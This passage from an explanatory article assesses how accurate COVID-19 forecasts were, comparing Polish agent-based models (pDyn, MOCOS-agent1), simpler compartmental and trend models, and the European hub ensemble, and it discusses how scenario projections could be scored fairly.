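The larger problem is that the team chose which forecast to report after seeing which was more accurate. It had made an optimistic and a pessimistic version, with different assumptions about undetected infections, and published results only for the pessimistic one. An official reading both in October could not have known which to believe. The team also did not compare the forecast with a simple baseline.

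The regional forecasts were less accurate than the national ones. Niedzielewski and colleagues had calibrated pDyn to national data, so the differences between its provincial forecasts came from the synthetic population, vaccinations, past restrictions and the locations of infections. They suggest that regional differences in people's willingness to seek tests or hospital treatment may explain some of the errors.

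The pDyn model predicted that 85.8% of adults would have recovered from the virus or been vaccinated by December 2021, when a national survey found antibodies in 80.8%. For the following spring, it predicted 92.9%, and the survey found 92.2%. But pDyn left out the Omicron wave, which infected many Poles between the two dates, so the close match in spring was probably partly luck.

Covasim's projection for Seattle in November 2020 also had mixed results, getting the trend in cases right but underestimating deaths. Like the pDyn forecast, it is a single example and can't show how often the model would be right.

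### The European hub

From March 2021, a European hub collected the same kind of forecasts for 32 countries. In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues compare 29 models with the ensemble over a year. They divide each score by that of a baseline that assumes no change, so a value below 1 is better than the baseline. The median was 0.71 for the ensemble and 1.04 for the individual models, so more than half of the individual models' scores were worse than the baseline's.

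The ensemble's scores for case forecasts worsened steadily from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead. Its scores for death forecasts worsened only from 0.69 to 0.76 over the same range.

Agent-based models took part, and members of both Polish teams are among the paper's authors. However, Sherratt and colleagues set out to evaluate the ensemble, not to compare types of model. They had only short descriptions of the teams' methods and did not record whether those methods changed during the year. They leave the effect of methods on accuracy to future work.

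### Does more detail give better forecasts?

An epidemic depends on who meets whom, which variant they carry and what the government closes. A model that represents these things can include a change before it affects the case counts, whereas a model that follows the trend can reflect it only afterwards. Niedzielewski and colleagues therefore argue that an agent-based model predicts well if it represents the basic processes of an epidemic accurately.

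The advantage should grow with the length of the forecast. Suppose a country has 100,000 cases a week, rising by 20% a week, and new restrictions begin today. Because of the delay between infection and a positive test, the restrictions don't affect next week's count, but after that cases fall by 20% a week.

| Weeks ahead | Trend continues | Actual cases | Error of the trend forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
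| 1 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 144,000 | 96,000 | 48,000 |
| 3 | 172,800 | 76,800 | 96,000 |

The opposing argument is that short forecasts depend mainly on recent data. Next week's cases mostly come from infections that have already happened, and the recent trend shows roughly how many there will be. A detailed model has more assumptions that can be wrong. It may also follow the latest data less closely. Bracher and colleagues suggest that models first built to explore policies have this weakness because their developers wanted them to fit the whole epidemic.

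One week ahead, the simpler models mostly scored better on cases. EpiNow2, which assumes that the current reproduction number will persist, had the best score in the autumn of 2020, and MIMUW, a compartmental model, had the best in early 2021. A rule that continues the recent trend was also hard to beat over one week in 2021, but two weeks ahead, in both studies, it did barely better than assuming no change.

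MOCOS-agent1 had much better two-week scores than anyone else in early 2021, which supports the case for detailed models. In autumn 2020, however, MOCOS-agent1, the ensemble and the volunteers had almost identical two-week scores for cases, even though restrictions changed often in that period, which should have given a detailed model its greatest advantage. One possible explanation is that the developers had learned by 2021 how Poles responded to restrictions. Bracher and colleagues report that both agent-based teams relied heavily on experience of earlier measures. If so, simulating contacts was useful only once the teams had data on how much people reduced their real ones.

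Death forecasts need to account for the delay of a few weeks between cases and deaths, which a model can represent without tracking individuals. In both studies, forecasts that continued the trend in deaths did worse than forecasts that assumed no change. MOCOS-agent1, the volunteers and the ensemble, which could all use this delay, beat both baselines.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of the model type from the effect of the team running it. There were only two agent-based entries, both in one country, over 22 weeks of forecasting. Their scores differed greatly: in the autumn of 2020, ICM-agentModel's score for deaths one week ahead was more than four times that of MOCOS-agent1. Local knowledge could also explain much of the success in Poland. The best one-week case score in 2021 came from a compartmental model whose developers were also Polish, and Bracher and colleagues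 think the two agent-based models were among those tuned most carefully to national conditions.

In a fairer test, the same team would submit two forecasts every week, one from its agent-based model and one from a simplified version without households or workplaces. Both would use the same data and policy assumptions. If the detailed version scored better over several waves, the team's skill could not explain the difference.

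### Testing a scenario projection

The weighted interval score is suitable for forecasts because every forecaster is trying to predict the same observed number. It is less suitable for scenario projections, where a poor score could result from an error in the model or from an assumption that did not come true. For example, the four scenarios in round 13 of the US Scenario Modeling Hub could not all match what happened.

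One partial solution is to score only the scenario whose assumptions came closest to what happened. Choosing the scenario with the most accurate curve instead would repeat the problem with the pDyn evaluation. Researchers can also rerun the original model with the policies and vaccinations that actually occurred, but without using later case data to adjust it. Suppose a team projected 700 hospital admissions on the assumption that 75% of people would get vaccinated, but only 60% did and there were 1,000 admissions. If a rerun with 60% gives 900, the wrong assumption accounts for 200 of the 300 admissions the projection missed, and the model accounts for the other 100. Edeling and colleagues did something similar with CovidSim when they replaced the assumed policy thresholds with ones estimated from real intensive care admissions.

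Even a successful rerun doesn't show that the model is right about the effect of a policy. Suppose a model projects 1,000 deaths with schools open and 800 with schools closed. The government closes the schools and 800 people die, as projected. If 1,200 would have died with schools open, the closure prevented 400 deaths, twice as many as the model estimated. Nobody can observe how many would have died with schools open. Researchers can compare regions that closed their schools at different times, but those regions usually differ in other ways.
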